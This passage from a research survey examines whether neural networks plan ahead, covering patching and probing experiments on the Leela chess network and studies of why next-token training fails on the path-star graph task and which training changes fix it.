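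They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square and layer with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered one and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55. In the knight puzzle, the square that matters most is h4 in the middle layers and g6, where the knight lands, in the late ones.

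Information about h4 therefore has to reach g6. When the researchers patched the outputs of individual attention heads, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight ran from the first move's landing square to the third move's, which lets it copy information from h4 to g6. The researchers set only that weight to zero, out of roughly 1.5 million attention weights. The log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, though the fall was smaller in most. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

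Other heads attend between squares according to how a particular piece moves. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, their test would block the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's current square. The network can then still consider the rook move, but it is harder for it to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. In 60% of the puzzles with more than three moves, the corresponding intervention reduced the log odds by at least 1.5. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

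Finally, they trained a probe, modelled on L12H12, to predict the landing square of the third move from that of the first. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

Jenner and colleagues give four limitations. They do not describe precisely how the network implements look-ahead, and they tested only a single line of play, so they did not test for search. The chess positions they used are unusually complex. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than other domains do, so the result may not carry over to language models.

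### Further ahead

In the knight puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. To separate such puzzles from others, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, labels each puzzle by its landing squares. The first square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight lands on g6 (1), the pawn captures on g6 (1) and the rook lands on h4 (2), so the puzzle belongs to set 112. If the three moves land on three different squares, the puzzle belongs to set 123.

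Cruz reused the earlier puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and collected 2,200 new puzzles with lines of exactly seven moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so a network that used it would be looking three of its own turns ahead. Patching results varied greatly between the sets of puzzles.

| Set | What happens in the line | Result of patching |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong effect at the third-move square; L12H12 is the most important head |
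| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Weaker effect at the third-move square; no head stands out |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Weakest effect at the third-move square; no head stands out |
| 11223 | The opponent captures the player's piece twice, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong effect at the fifth-move square |
| 11234 | After the first capture, every move lands on a new square | Moderate effect at the fifth-move square |
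| 11233 | The fifth move captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Hardly any effect at the fifth-move square |

The same ordering appears at the third and fifth moves, but only partly at the seventh. A future move matters most when it follows an opponent's capture of the player's last-moved piece, and least when it captures the piece the opponent just moved. Cruz reports this ordering without explaining it. It may be that a recapture is often easy to find when the time comes, so it adds little to the case for the present move.

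In set 1123456, probe accuracy also declines as the future move gets further away, and it is low for the seventh move. Cruz writes in the abstract that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead", but in an appendix describes the seventh-move probe as only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Patching the seventh-move square has a small effect in most sets. Cruz concludes that seven moves is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

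The weak result for the seventh move may reflect a limit of the test rather than of Leela. To get enough seven-move puzzles, Cruz relaxed the filters. Leela had to give at least 50% probability to each of the first three moves, but not to the later ones, and the opponent's first reply no longer had to be obvious. Some puzzles may therefore have a seventh move that Leela would never have played, or one that depends on the opponent's choice, and no probe could read such a move reliably. The seventh move may also be unnecessary to justify a good first move. The data support the claim that Leela makes weak use of the seventh move in these puzzles, but they don't show that it can't look that far ahead.

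The opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the line, had no significant direct effect in any set when they had their own landing squares, although a program that worked through the line one move at a time would need them. Probes can decode these moves quite well, so the information is present, perhaps in a form that patching one square does not disrupt. Jenner and colleagues had found the same for the second move and suggested two explanations. The reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or losing track of the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse, since a winning move would be at least as good against a weaker reply.

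The heads are also specialised. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 matters more when it doesn't. Two heads in layer 11 matter more for set 111, where all three moves land on the same square. Leela may therefore have several look-ahead mechanisms, each suited to a kind of position, and a study that tested only L12H12 on set 123 would have found very little.

### Two lines at once

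Jenner and colleagues had left open whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and gave a high probability to one continuation of each line. The two lines also had to use different squares and could not end in checkmate. Of just over four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

With the lines labelled A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect. Cruz concludes from this that the network considers several lines. The published results come from small groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

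Even with larger groups, this would be weak evidence of search. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so when two moves share most of the total, lowering B's probability raises A's. The experiment shows look-ahead along line B, because information at B's third-move square supports B's first move. The network seems to do the same for line A, but it could produce this result without comparing the two lines before the final scoring, where all moves compete. L12H12 also carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between lines except in a few positions that Cruz constructed by hand, with two different ways to force checkmate. In those positions the head did connect squares from different lines, but the network sometimes played neither winning move.

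### What stored patterns would predict

Leela could also be strong at chess because it has learned very many tactical patterns. One pattern might make the knight sacrifice more likely whenever pieces are arranged in a certain way around g6, h4 and the enemy king. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, which a network could play because of its geometry without computing the moves that follow. If Leela chose each move by combining many such patterns, it would be using a bag of heuristics, like the ones researchers found in Othello-GPT and in models doing arithmetic.

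This account explains much of the evidence. The pattern involves h4, so damaging the activations there should make the network less sure of the sacrifice. The account also explains the probe's result. The puzzles have forced solutions and the current board largely determines the third move, so a network that recognised the tactic could make h4 decodable without following the moves in order. The separate heads for checkmates, the large differences between puzzle sets and the lack of an effect from the opponent's moves are roughly what a collection of specialised rules would produce.

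Some results fit the stored-pattern account less well. The rook's current square is as much a part of the pattern as its destination, yet Cruz found that patching the squares where pieces start had a negligible effect. The stored-pattern account could explain this with an extra assumption, that the network gathers all the evidence for a pattern at the destination square. Look-ahead already predicts the result, given that the final score for a move comes partly from its landing square.

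L12H12 is also hard to explain with the pattern account. The head responds to the same relation between landing squares whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. Storing each combination whole would not explain this reuse. But the rule has exceptions, including sets 12334 and 12344, and Cruz describes the behaviour as general pattern matching. So a pattern account can still explain the head's behaviour if the patterns are abstract enough to apply at different depths.

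The experiment with the piece-movement heads is harder to explain by heuristics. The rook has not yet reached h4, but blocking the rook heads from reading that square greatly impairs the network's output, while blocking the knight and bishop heads does not. There is no obvious reason for a rule about the current board to depend on what a rook would attack from a square it hasn't reached.

A heuristic explanation is still possible, because "a rook on h4 would give check" is a fact about the present board that a network could learn to compute with a fixed rule. However, a rule about a specific future move that changes the present choice is itself look-ahead, so the two accounts overlap here. The experiments do not establish whether Leela works out the consequences of the rook move in each new position or retrieves them from patterns it has encountered before. Cruz says the data cannot show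 whether this is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

Unfamiliar positions might help distinguish look-ahead from stored patterns, because stored patterns should fail there first. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tried this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* with a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that also plays without search. They trained it to reproduce the best moves of Stockfish, a conventional engine, in about 528 million positions, after removing every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one where White has three queens or a player has two bishops on the same colour.

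The network fully solved 58.8% of 1,000 ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles with the removed features, so it can't have memorised whole positions. Local patterns could still explain the result, since a board with an extra queen may look normal around the king, where the tactic takes place.

The network did much worse on more extreme boards, where Mészáros and colleagues gave White two to four rooks and between three and 15 knights, and left Black only a king. Its moves were still legal 90.2% of the time, but they matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2.0% of positions and one of its top ten in 13.8%. Agreement with Stockfish is a harsh measure here, because many moves may win when a side has so many pieces. Still, a general search procedure should cope with a lone king, so the poor results are evidence against one in this network. They are much weaker evidence against short look-ahead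 in Leela, which could exist even if it depends on familiar positions. Mészáros and colleagues measured only the moves, and nobody has yet run the patching experiments on Leela with boards this strange.

### How often the network looks ahead

None of these experiments measures how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the starting set, and puzzles are unusual positions because only one move wins. Jenner and colleagues chose them because look-ahead seemed especially likely there, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position.

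The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first and second moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. In most of these puzzles, the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects are generally much stronger in puzzles where the two moves share a square. In the other puzzles, the result for L12H12 reverses, and zeroing the weight between the first-move and third-move squares does less damage than zeroing all the other weights in the head.

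A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the average effect when the squares coincide and d the average when they differ. The filtered puzzles then have a mean effect of

0.83s + 0.17d

and the original mix would have 0.47s + 0.53d. If d were zero, returning to the original mix would cut the mean by 43%. The real reduction from this source should be smaller, because most of the effects persist in weaker form when the squares differ. But the calculation assumes that easy puzzles produce the same effects as hard ones of the same type, which no one has checked.

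Dropping the easy puzzles could push the measured effects up or down, because look-ahead is probably unnecessary for puzzles a weak network can solve, but Leela may use it anyway. The choice of altered boards pushes the effects up, because the researchers selected changes that affected Leela but barely changed the weak network's evaluation of the move. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism, but it makes the average effect a poor guide to how much the mechanism contributes to ordinary play.

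The filter also removed every puzzle that Leela got wrong. A network might fail because it did not look ahead, or because it looked ahead and then played a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found evidence of the second kind of failure in the same network, which they put at about 95 million parameters.

### Winning moves that the last layers discard

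Sandmann and colleagues read off a policy after every layer by switching off everything that later layers would add and passing the unfinished activations to the network's normal output stage. They then had these policies play one another. Ratings rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,117 by layer 11. The policies after layers 12 and 13 reached 1,356 and 1,670, and the complete network reached 2,268. Much of the playing strength therefore appears in the layers around L12H12, though plenty of other computation happens there too.

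The moves preferred by successive layers look like a sequence of chess heuristics. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the early layers favour captures, and layers 9 and 10 favour a queen check. Layer 12 gives 52% probability to a rook move to h6, and the complete network gives 88% to the correct knight sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues treat the rook move as another heuristic preference. But it is also the final move of the correct line, played after the opponent takes the knight, so the layer 12 reading may reflect a move that the network was representing for later.

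In many puzzles, the winning move is the network's top choice at some layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also saw correct solutions appear and disappear in four other Leela networks.

A correct move in a middle layer could be luck. The winning moves in the forgotten puzzles are mostly checks and captures, which the earlier layers tend to rate highly anyway. In one example, a queen sacrifice that forces mate already has 63% probability after the first layer, before the network could have calculated much.

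Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third-move square reduced the network's preference for the winning move by a larger amount than 95% of the same patches at random squares. This was true of 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles suitable for the test. A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy in forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% in solved ones.

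A stricter test checked whether the winning move's lead in the middle of the network depended on look-ahead. The researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still led at the second-to-last layer, then cut the same L12H12 connection as before. The move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting a matching connection in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes, but a good share of the forgotten solutions could still come from something simpler than look-ahead.

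The final layer then favours a different move, which is quiet in 68.3% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. When they steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggression would help even if the network had no stored solution. In a broader set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer.

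The value output also casts doubt on how complete the internal solutions are. In the forgotten puzzles, it gives the player an average win probability of 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% after the winning move is played. So the network represents the third move of the line without reliably evaluating the line as winning.

Even so, the forgotten puzzles show the risk of inferring too much from failure. Judging Leela only by its moves would suggest that it did not look ahead in any of them, but in most of the ones that Sandmann and colleagues could test, the third-move square still influenced the winning move's score.

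## The path-star graph: a small planning task that next-token training fails

Leela's training on search results rewarded looking ahead, but language models learn mostly from finished text, by predicting each token from the ones before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that such training can stop a network from learning to look ahead, even when the task is tiny and examples are plentiful. Three different networks trained this way solved their path-finding puzzle no more often than by guessing.

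### One graph, solved in two directions

A path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms leading away from it. The arms all have the same length and never meet, and the goal is the last node of one of them. The network has to write out the path from the start to the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand:

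```
      9 → 1 → 3
    ↗
  4 → 8 → 2 → 7
    ↘
      5 → 10 → 6
```

The start is 4 and the goal is 7, so the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The network doesn't receive the drawing. Its prompt lists the edges in random order, each as a pair with the node nearer the start first, and then gives the start and the goal:

2 7, 4 5, 1 3, 10 6, 4 8, 9 1, 5 10, 8 2, 4 9; start 4, goal 7

The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from one example to the next, so it is no use memorising that 8 leads to 7.

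One way to solve the puzzle is to look ahead along the arms. Three pairs begin with 4, leading to 8, 5 and 9, and nothing near the start shows which is right. The solver has to follow 8 to 2 to 7, 5 to 10 to 6, and 9 to 1 to 3 before choosing.

The other way is to read the path backward from the goal. The only pair that ends in 7 is 2 7, the only pair that ends in 2 is 8 2, and the only pair that ends in 8 is 4 8, which begins with the start node. This takes three lookups and no choices, however many arms the graph has.

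Either way, the solver has to work out a later node in the answer before it can write 8. This is the backward half of planning, in which a later output shapes an earlier one. After 8, the solver doesn't need to plan, because each node leads to only one other.

### How the shortcut replaces the plan

Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so for a prompt p and an answer r₁, r₂, …, training maximises

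Σ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

The example therefore becomes four separate exercises:

| Answer tokens supplied | Token to predict | A sufficient method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Copy the start from the prompt |
| 4 | 8 | Follow every arm, or trace back from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the pair that begins with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the pair that begins with 2 |

Only the prediction of 8 requires look-ahead. The model can predict 2 and 7 with a single lookup each in the edge list, which transformers learn easily. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was actually responding to its trainer's involuntary cues to stop. In this task, the correct previous node serves as the cue.

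The shortcut gives the right answer on every training example, so more data won't correct it. It also makes the first step harder to learn. Without access to the previous node, the network would have to find 2 in some other way, for example as the node that leads to 7, and would then be one lookup away from 8. The network could learn the backward route in stages like this from the later nodes. But once the shortcut predicts those nodes perfectly, they produce almost no error to learn from, and the network must learn the whole computation from the first step alone.

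Bachmann and Nagarajan call this first node the indecipherable token and give a rough argument for why it is so hard to learn on its own. Suppose the solution takes l steps and the network could use any of c operations at each. One operation might be to find a node in the edge list and read the token a fixed number of places before it, where only one number is right. There are c^l possible combinations, which is 10,000 for ten operations and four steps. A single wrong step sends the trace to an arbitrary part of the graph, so a nearly correct combination predicts the first node no better than an entirely wrong one. If the network got feedback on each step separately, there would be only 40 possibilities to check.

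This is an intuition about why learning is hard, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge they have no formal proof. They also describe an exception that applies to this task. Every step of the backward route is the same lookup, so a learner that tended to repeat one operation would have only c possibilities to try.

At test time, the network no longer receives the correct answer. If it has learned only the shortcut, it writes the start, picks one of the d neighbouring nodes at random, and follows that arm correctly to its end. The probability of a correct path is then

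1/d × 1 × … × 1 = 1/d

With five arms, this is 20%. Accuracy on single tokens would hide the failure. On a five-node path, given the correct earlier nodes, such a network would predict four nodes correctly every time and the remaining one a fifth of the time, averaging 84%.

### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two models from scratch, a 12-layer transformer called GPT-Mini and a recurrent network called Mamba. They also tested GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer language model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text.

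Each experiment used 200,000 examples, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. Within each experiment, the training and test graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length, so the networks were not tested on unfamiliar shapes. Training generally continued until the networks got every training example right. Since networks sometimes generalise long after they have memorised their data, the researchers also trained those that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data.

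On new graphs with five arms and five nodes per path (counting the start), GPT-Mini found the correct path 19.1% of the time, GPT-2 Large 19.4% and Mamba 20.2%. With two arms, all three scored between 48.5% and 49.8%, whether the paths had five nodes or 20. The results for GPT-2 Large show how much depended on the form of the training:

| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing | Standard training | First node only | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
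|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

An accuracy of 1/d fits the shortcut account but does not prove it. To test for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step and checked whether the network followed that arm to its end, even if the goal was on another arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, the three networks did so between 95.9% and 100% of the time. With 20 arms they never did, but they had trouble fitting even the training examples for those graphs, so their failures there are weak evidence for or against the shortcut.

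The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node after the start, and it still did no better than guessing. If the shortcut did its damage by trapping the network in a bad solution, removing the later nodes should have helped. So the first step is too hard to learn from its own examples alone, and the shortcut matters because it lets the network predict the later nodes without learning what might have helped it predict the first.

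Other researchers have reproduced the failure. Frydenlund trained a six-layer transformer on two million examples, reshuffling the edges on every pass, with 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. Every run learned the reversed path, but none learned the forward path or the first node alone. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that accuracy on two-arm graphs stayed at 50% however much data they used. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), accuracy on five-arm graphs is again about 20%. The cause is more contested. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed the failure on graphs of only nine nodes but denied that the shortcut is the sole reason for it.

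### Reversed paths and teacherless training

If the network has to write the path backward, as 7, 2, 8, 4, it can find each node with one lookup from the node before it. All three networks learned to do this on graphs with up to ten arms, scoring at least 96.2%. So they could read the edge list and follow an edge in either direction.

Bachmann and Nagarajan take success on the reversed task as confirmation that networks can learn the right-to-left solution. But it does not show that a network can complete the whole chain of lookups internally, as it would have to in the forward task before writing 8. A network that writes the path backward gets a new pass for each lookup and can read its previous answer from the text.

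Teacherless training provides better evidence. The researchers replaced the correct answer in the network's input with copies of a meaningless token, one per position, and kept the targets the same. They used the same meaningless tokens at test time. The network had to predict 8, 2 and 7 from the prompt alone, without a previous node to look up. The technique comes from *PaSS* (2023), a method for generating text faster by drafting several tokens at once.

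This made the task much harder to learn. Mamba never succeeded, and GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, with two arms and five nodes per path. GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs with paths of five or ten nodes, but failed on paths of 20 nodes and on graphs with 20 arms. In most failures, the networks could not fit even the training examples.

The successes are still informative, especially compared with the experiment on the first node alone. In both set-ups, GPT-2 Large had to work out the first node from the prompt, because the meaningless tokens add no information about the graph. With teacherless training, it also had to predict the later nodes. On five-arm graphs, this raised its accuracy from 18.9% on the first node to 99.0% on the entire path. This is the best evidence that predicting the later nodes can help the network learn to choose the first one, and that standard training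 loses this benefit. But it comes from a single pretrained model and a few graph sizes.

On the five-arm graphs, GPT-2 Large also became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it learned to trace the path back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the trained model must compute and store the whole path before it writes the first node, but they did not test this by intervening on its activations. Whatever the mechanism, choosing the right arm 99% of the time from a shuffled list requires internal look-ahead, so the architecture does not rule out planning on this task.

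### Two objections to next-token prediction

Critics often argue that a model that produces one token at a time can't plan. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any kind of text, including text that took planning to write. Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish two objections to next-token prediction that still apply. One is that errors accumulate as a model generates text, and the other is that what a model learns from teacher forcing can be flawed.

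In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a well-known version of the objection that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, that probability is about 13%. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats it as an open empirical question whether real systems behave this way when a verifier checks their output.

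Bachmann and Nagarajan instead reply that a model whose errors accumulate may have learned a good plan but failed to carry it out. It still gives most of the probability to the right token at each step, so a program that detects errors and backtracks could recover the plan.

Their own objection is that training may never produce an accurate predictor. On path-star graphs, the error comes at the first step, and the rest of the path is nearly flawless. When they gave GPT-Mini the correct first node, its accuracy hardly fell even on paths of 40 nodes, so accumulating errors can't explain the result.

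They add that no program wrapped around the model can fix this kind of failure afterwards. That is true in the sense that the model has no plan for a wrapper to recover. A wrapper could still solve the puzzle by making the model try each arm in turn until it reached the goal, which would take at most five attempts on a five-arm graph. But the wrapper would then be doing the search, and the model would only be following edges.

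### From failed training to trained language models

The path-star result shows that a network trained on next tokens does not always learn to plan when planning would improve its predictions. The training loss strongly rewarded finding the right first node, and the networks had enough examples to learn from. GPT-2 Large could also represent a solution, since it learned one under teacherless training.

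The task is also unusually hard to learn. The node labels have no meaning, all the arms look alike, and a half-finished trace does not help predict the first node. In text, a partial plan is probably more useful, since a model with only a rough idea of the rhyme at the end of a line could predict the words leading up to it slightly better. This does not show that language models learn such plans, but it makes the graph a poor guide to whether they do.

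Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem extends to stories. A novelist may have to decide on a character's secret before writing the conflict it explains. A model trained on the finished novel can predict the resolution from the conflict and the secret, which are both already in the text. They conjecture that the model would then learn to write arbitrary conflicts and contrive resolutions for them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. In their experiments on three-digit addition, teacherless training needed fewer examples than standard training but more than training on reversed answers.

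Larger language models do better on the graphs themselves. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) trained models to produce only the first node, each on a single arm length. A small transformer trained from scratch learned the task when each arm had three nodes beyond the start, as in the worked example, but failed at four. This is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, since their shortest arms had four nodes. After further training on the task, the language models GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B succeeded with arms of five nodes. GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a model as successful if its accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of arms. Even so, language models can do some of the look-ahead that GPT-2 Large failed to learn, in a single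 pass. In the same paper, models trained to write out the backward trace first solved paths requiring 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

The failure also depends on where the network gets the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), networks memorised the edges of one very large path-star graph in their weights instead of reading them from the prompt. After training on the paths to some of the end nodes, they could find the paths to others. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to how the networks represented the nodes, which made distances across the graph easy to read. A network with such a representation can choose the right arm without tracing it node by node, so this success is not clear evidence of planning either.

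Bachmann and Nagarajan measured their networks' outputs and did not look for plans in the activations, so their result does not show how a language model writes a good couplet.

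## Why path-star training fails, and the changes that make it succeed

Transformers might fail at the path-star task because they can't do the computation, because next-token prediction can't teach it, or because the training examples are too uniform to learn it from. Researchers have since changed the set-up piece by piece to find out why. They have shown that transformers can do the computation and that quite small changes make the task learnable on small graphs, in some cases without changing next-token prediction.

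### What a transformer can express

Frydenlund's 2024 paper proves that transformers can represent a solution to the path-star task. The proof uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those in a transformer's layers. If a RASP program solves a task, some transformer can solve it too, although training may never produce one that does.

The simplest of these programs start at the last node of each arm and carry its label back along the arm, one edge at a time, until it reaches a neighbour of the start. The network then chooses the neighbour that has received the goal's label. The number of layers needed is proportional to the path's length. Another program doubles the length of its jumps at each stage, joining two one-edge links into a two-edge link, two of those into a four-edge link, and so on. Its number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the path's length,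 but the network needs spare tokens to store intermediate results.

These programs are for networks in which every token can read every other. Language models are usually decoder-only transformers, in which a token can read only the tokens before it. Frydenlund proves that they can also solve the task, with a more complicated program. In the example from the previous section, the edge list was

2 7, 4 5, 1 3, 10 6, 4 8, 9 1, 5 10, 8 2, 4 9

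and the goal was 7. At the pair 8 2, the network can read the earlier pair 2 7 and record that 8 leads to 7. It can't pass this back to the pair 4 8, which comes earlier in the list, so it has to bring the information from 4 8 forward instead. The network therefore needs one rule for edges that appear in path order and another for edges that don't, and the order changes with every example.

Frydenlund's 2025 paper tests how much this matters by keeping each arm's edges in path order while mixing the arms together. Decoder-only networks could then learn the task with ordinary training, so the one-way flow of information accounts for some of the difficulty but doesn't make a solution impossible.

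### The same graph with different goals

Encoder-only transformers have no such restriction. In the 2024 experiments, Frydenlund trained them to fill in randomly hidden nodes of the answer. Four of 11 runs succeeded with two arms and five nodes per path, but none succeeded with three or more arms.

Many of the failed runs had memorised their training data. With D arms, M nodes per path (counting the start) and |V| possible labels, the number of graph-and-goal combinations is

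Z = D × |V|! / (|V| − D(M − 1) − 1)!

For five arms, five nodes per path and 100 labels, Z is about 5 × 10⁴¹. A training set of two million examples will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so the network can link the right answer to an accidental combination of nodes in the prompt.

Frydenlund therefore added a second copy of each graph with a different goal. The nine edges above might appear once with goal 7 and answer 4, 8, 2, 7, and once with goal 6 and answer 4, 5, 10, 6. The rest of the prompt doesn't determine which answer is correct, so the network has to use the goal.

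With the repeated graphs, all 11 encoder-only runs learned the two-arm task, but only one learned the five-arm task. A larger model with more layers learned the five-arm task in all 11 runs, compared with two without the repeated graphs. Decoder-only networks improved much less. The repeated graphs stopped them from memorising the training data when there were three to five arms, but the networks still never learned to choose the right arm.

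Frydenlund also used teacher forcing to train an encoder-decoder model, which reads the whole graph without restriction and then writes the answer one token at a time. With repeated graphs, a few runs succeeded, including three of 11 on three-arm graphs. Teacher forcing therefore makes success unlikely in these conditions but does not rule it out.

### Easier versions of the same problem

Frydenlund (2025) agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan that training fails because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier nodes, which Frydenlund calls excess supervision. Unlike them, Frydenlund argues that training needn't block the resulting shortcut, as long as the network also learns from easier versions of the tracing problem.

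If the goal is node 7, for instance, finding node 2 takes one backward step and finding node 8 takes two. A network that can find node 2 only needs to repeat that step to find node 8.

Frydenlund tested this on eight-layer decoder-only networks with 100 million newly generated examples per run. Ordinary training still failed, but several changes made small graphs learnable.

One change that helped was to let the goal during training be any node on the arm instead of only the last, so some examples required fewer backward steps. Another was to mix paths of different lengths. Varying the number of arms did not seem to help, as one would expect if networks need practice with shorter traces. The two changes that helped keep teacher forcing and next-token prediction, and the shortcut remains available, so the shortcut alone can't explain the original failure.

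Hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training also worked. If the network has to predict 2 without seeing 8, it can't find 2 by looking up what follows 8, and has to trace back from 7. This may also be why teacherless training worked for GPT-2 Large, since hiding the entire answer includes traces of every length.

Frydenlund found that networks could learn path-star graphs by training on branching trees, without seeing a plain path-star graph until the test. The trees contained smaller branching problems that resembled the full task. Training directly on path-star graphs left out these smaller problems, which the networks needed, even though training on the same kind of graph as the test is usually the safest choice.

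Some of these successes are easy to miss. *The Belief State Transformer (2024)* also tried varying the goal and, according to Frydenlund, found that the network did not learn the task. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment under roughly the original conditions, three of 20 runs succeeded. If each run has a 15% chance of success, five runs will all fail 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so a few failures are weak evidence that a set-up is unlearnable.

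### Following an arm

Another experiment separates following an arm from choosing one. Frydenlund trained networks to write out the first and last node of every arm before giving the answer. A network that gets these pairs right only has to look up the goal among them to choose the correct arm. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. The networks identified the first nodes and the last nodes correctly, and sorted one of the two sets as the exercise required, but could not match each first node to the last node of the same arm.

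To match a first node to a last node, the network only has to follow a fixed chain of edges from one end to the other, without choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that the task is hard because it requires reconstructing an arm, and doubts that this should count as a planning problem.

The failure is still relevant to planning. To write 8 because it leads to 7, a network must somehow connect the two nodes internally, so a network that can't reconstruct the arm can't look ahead either. But the failure is not specific to looking ahead, since the networks also failed when they only had to report which nodes were connected.

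It is still unclear why the chain is so hard to learn from the final answer alone. *The Belief State Transformer* compares it to parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A learner that ignores a single digit does no better than guessing, so there is no partial progress for training to reward. According to the paper, once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity.

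This explains why the problem can be very hard, but it doesn't show that the graphs in these experiments can't be learned. Frydenlund tested the related idea that the task is hard because the answer depends on a single token, the goal. If so, putting several nodes from the correct arm in the question should help more than varying a single goal node. It helped less, although Frydenlund notes that the extra nodes may have added too much noise for a fair test.

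### Changing what the network predicts

Other researchers changed the training objective. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues argue in *The Factorization Curse (2024)* that next-token training teaches a network to use information in only one direction. They instead hide a random share of the tokens in each example, from none to all, and train the network to restore them. The network sometimes has to find 8 when 2 is visible, which takes one backward lookup, and sometimes when the whole path is hidden.

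On two-arm graphs, this network scored 100%, while one trained with next-token prediction scored 50%. A network trained on each sequence and its reversal scored 49%, so adding reversed examples was not enough. Kitouni and colleagues used different architectures for the different objectives, but they say they got consistent results when they repeated their experiments with one architecture.

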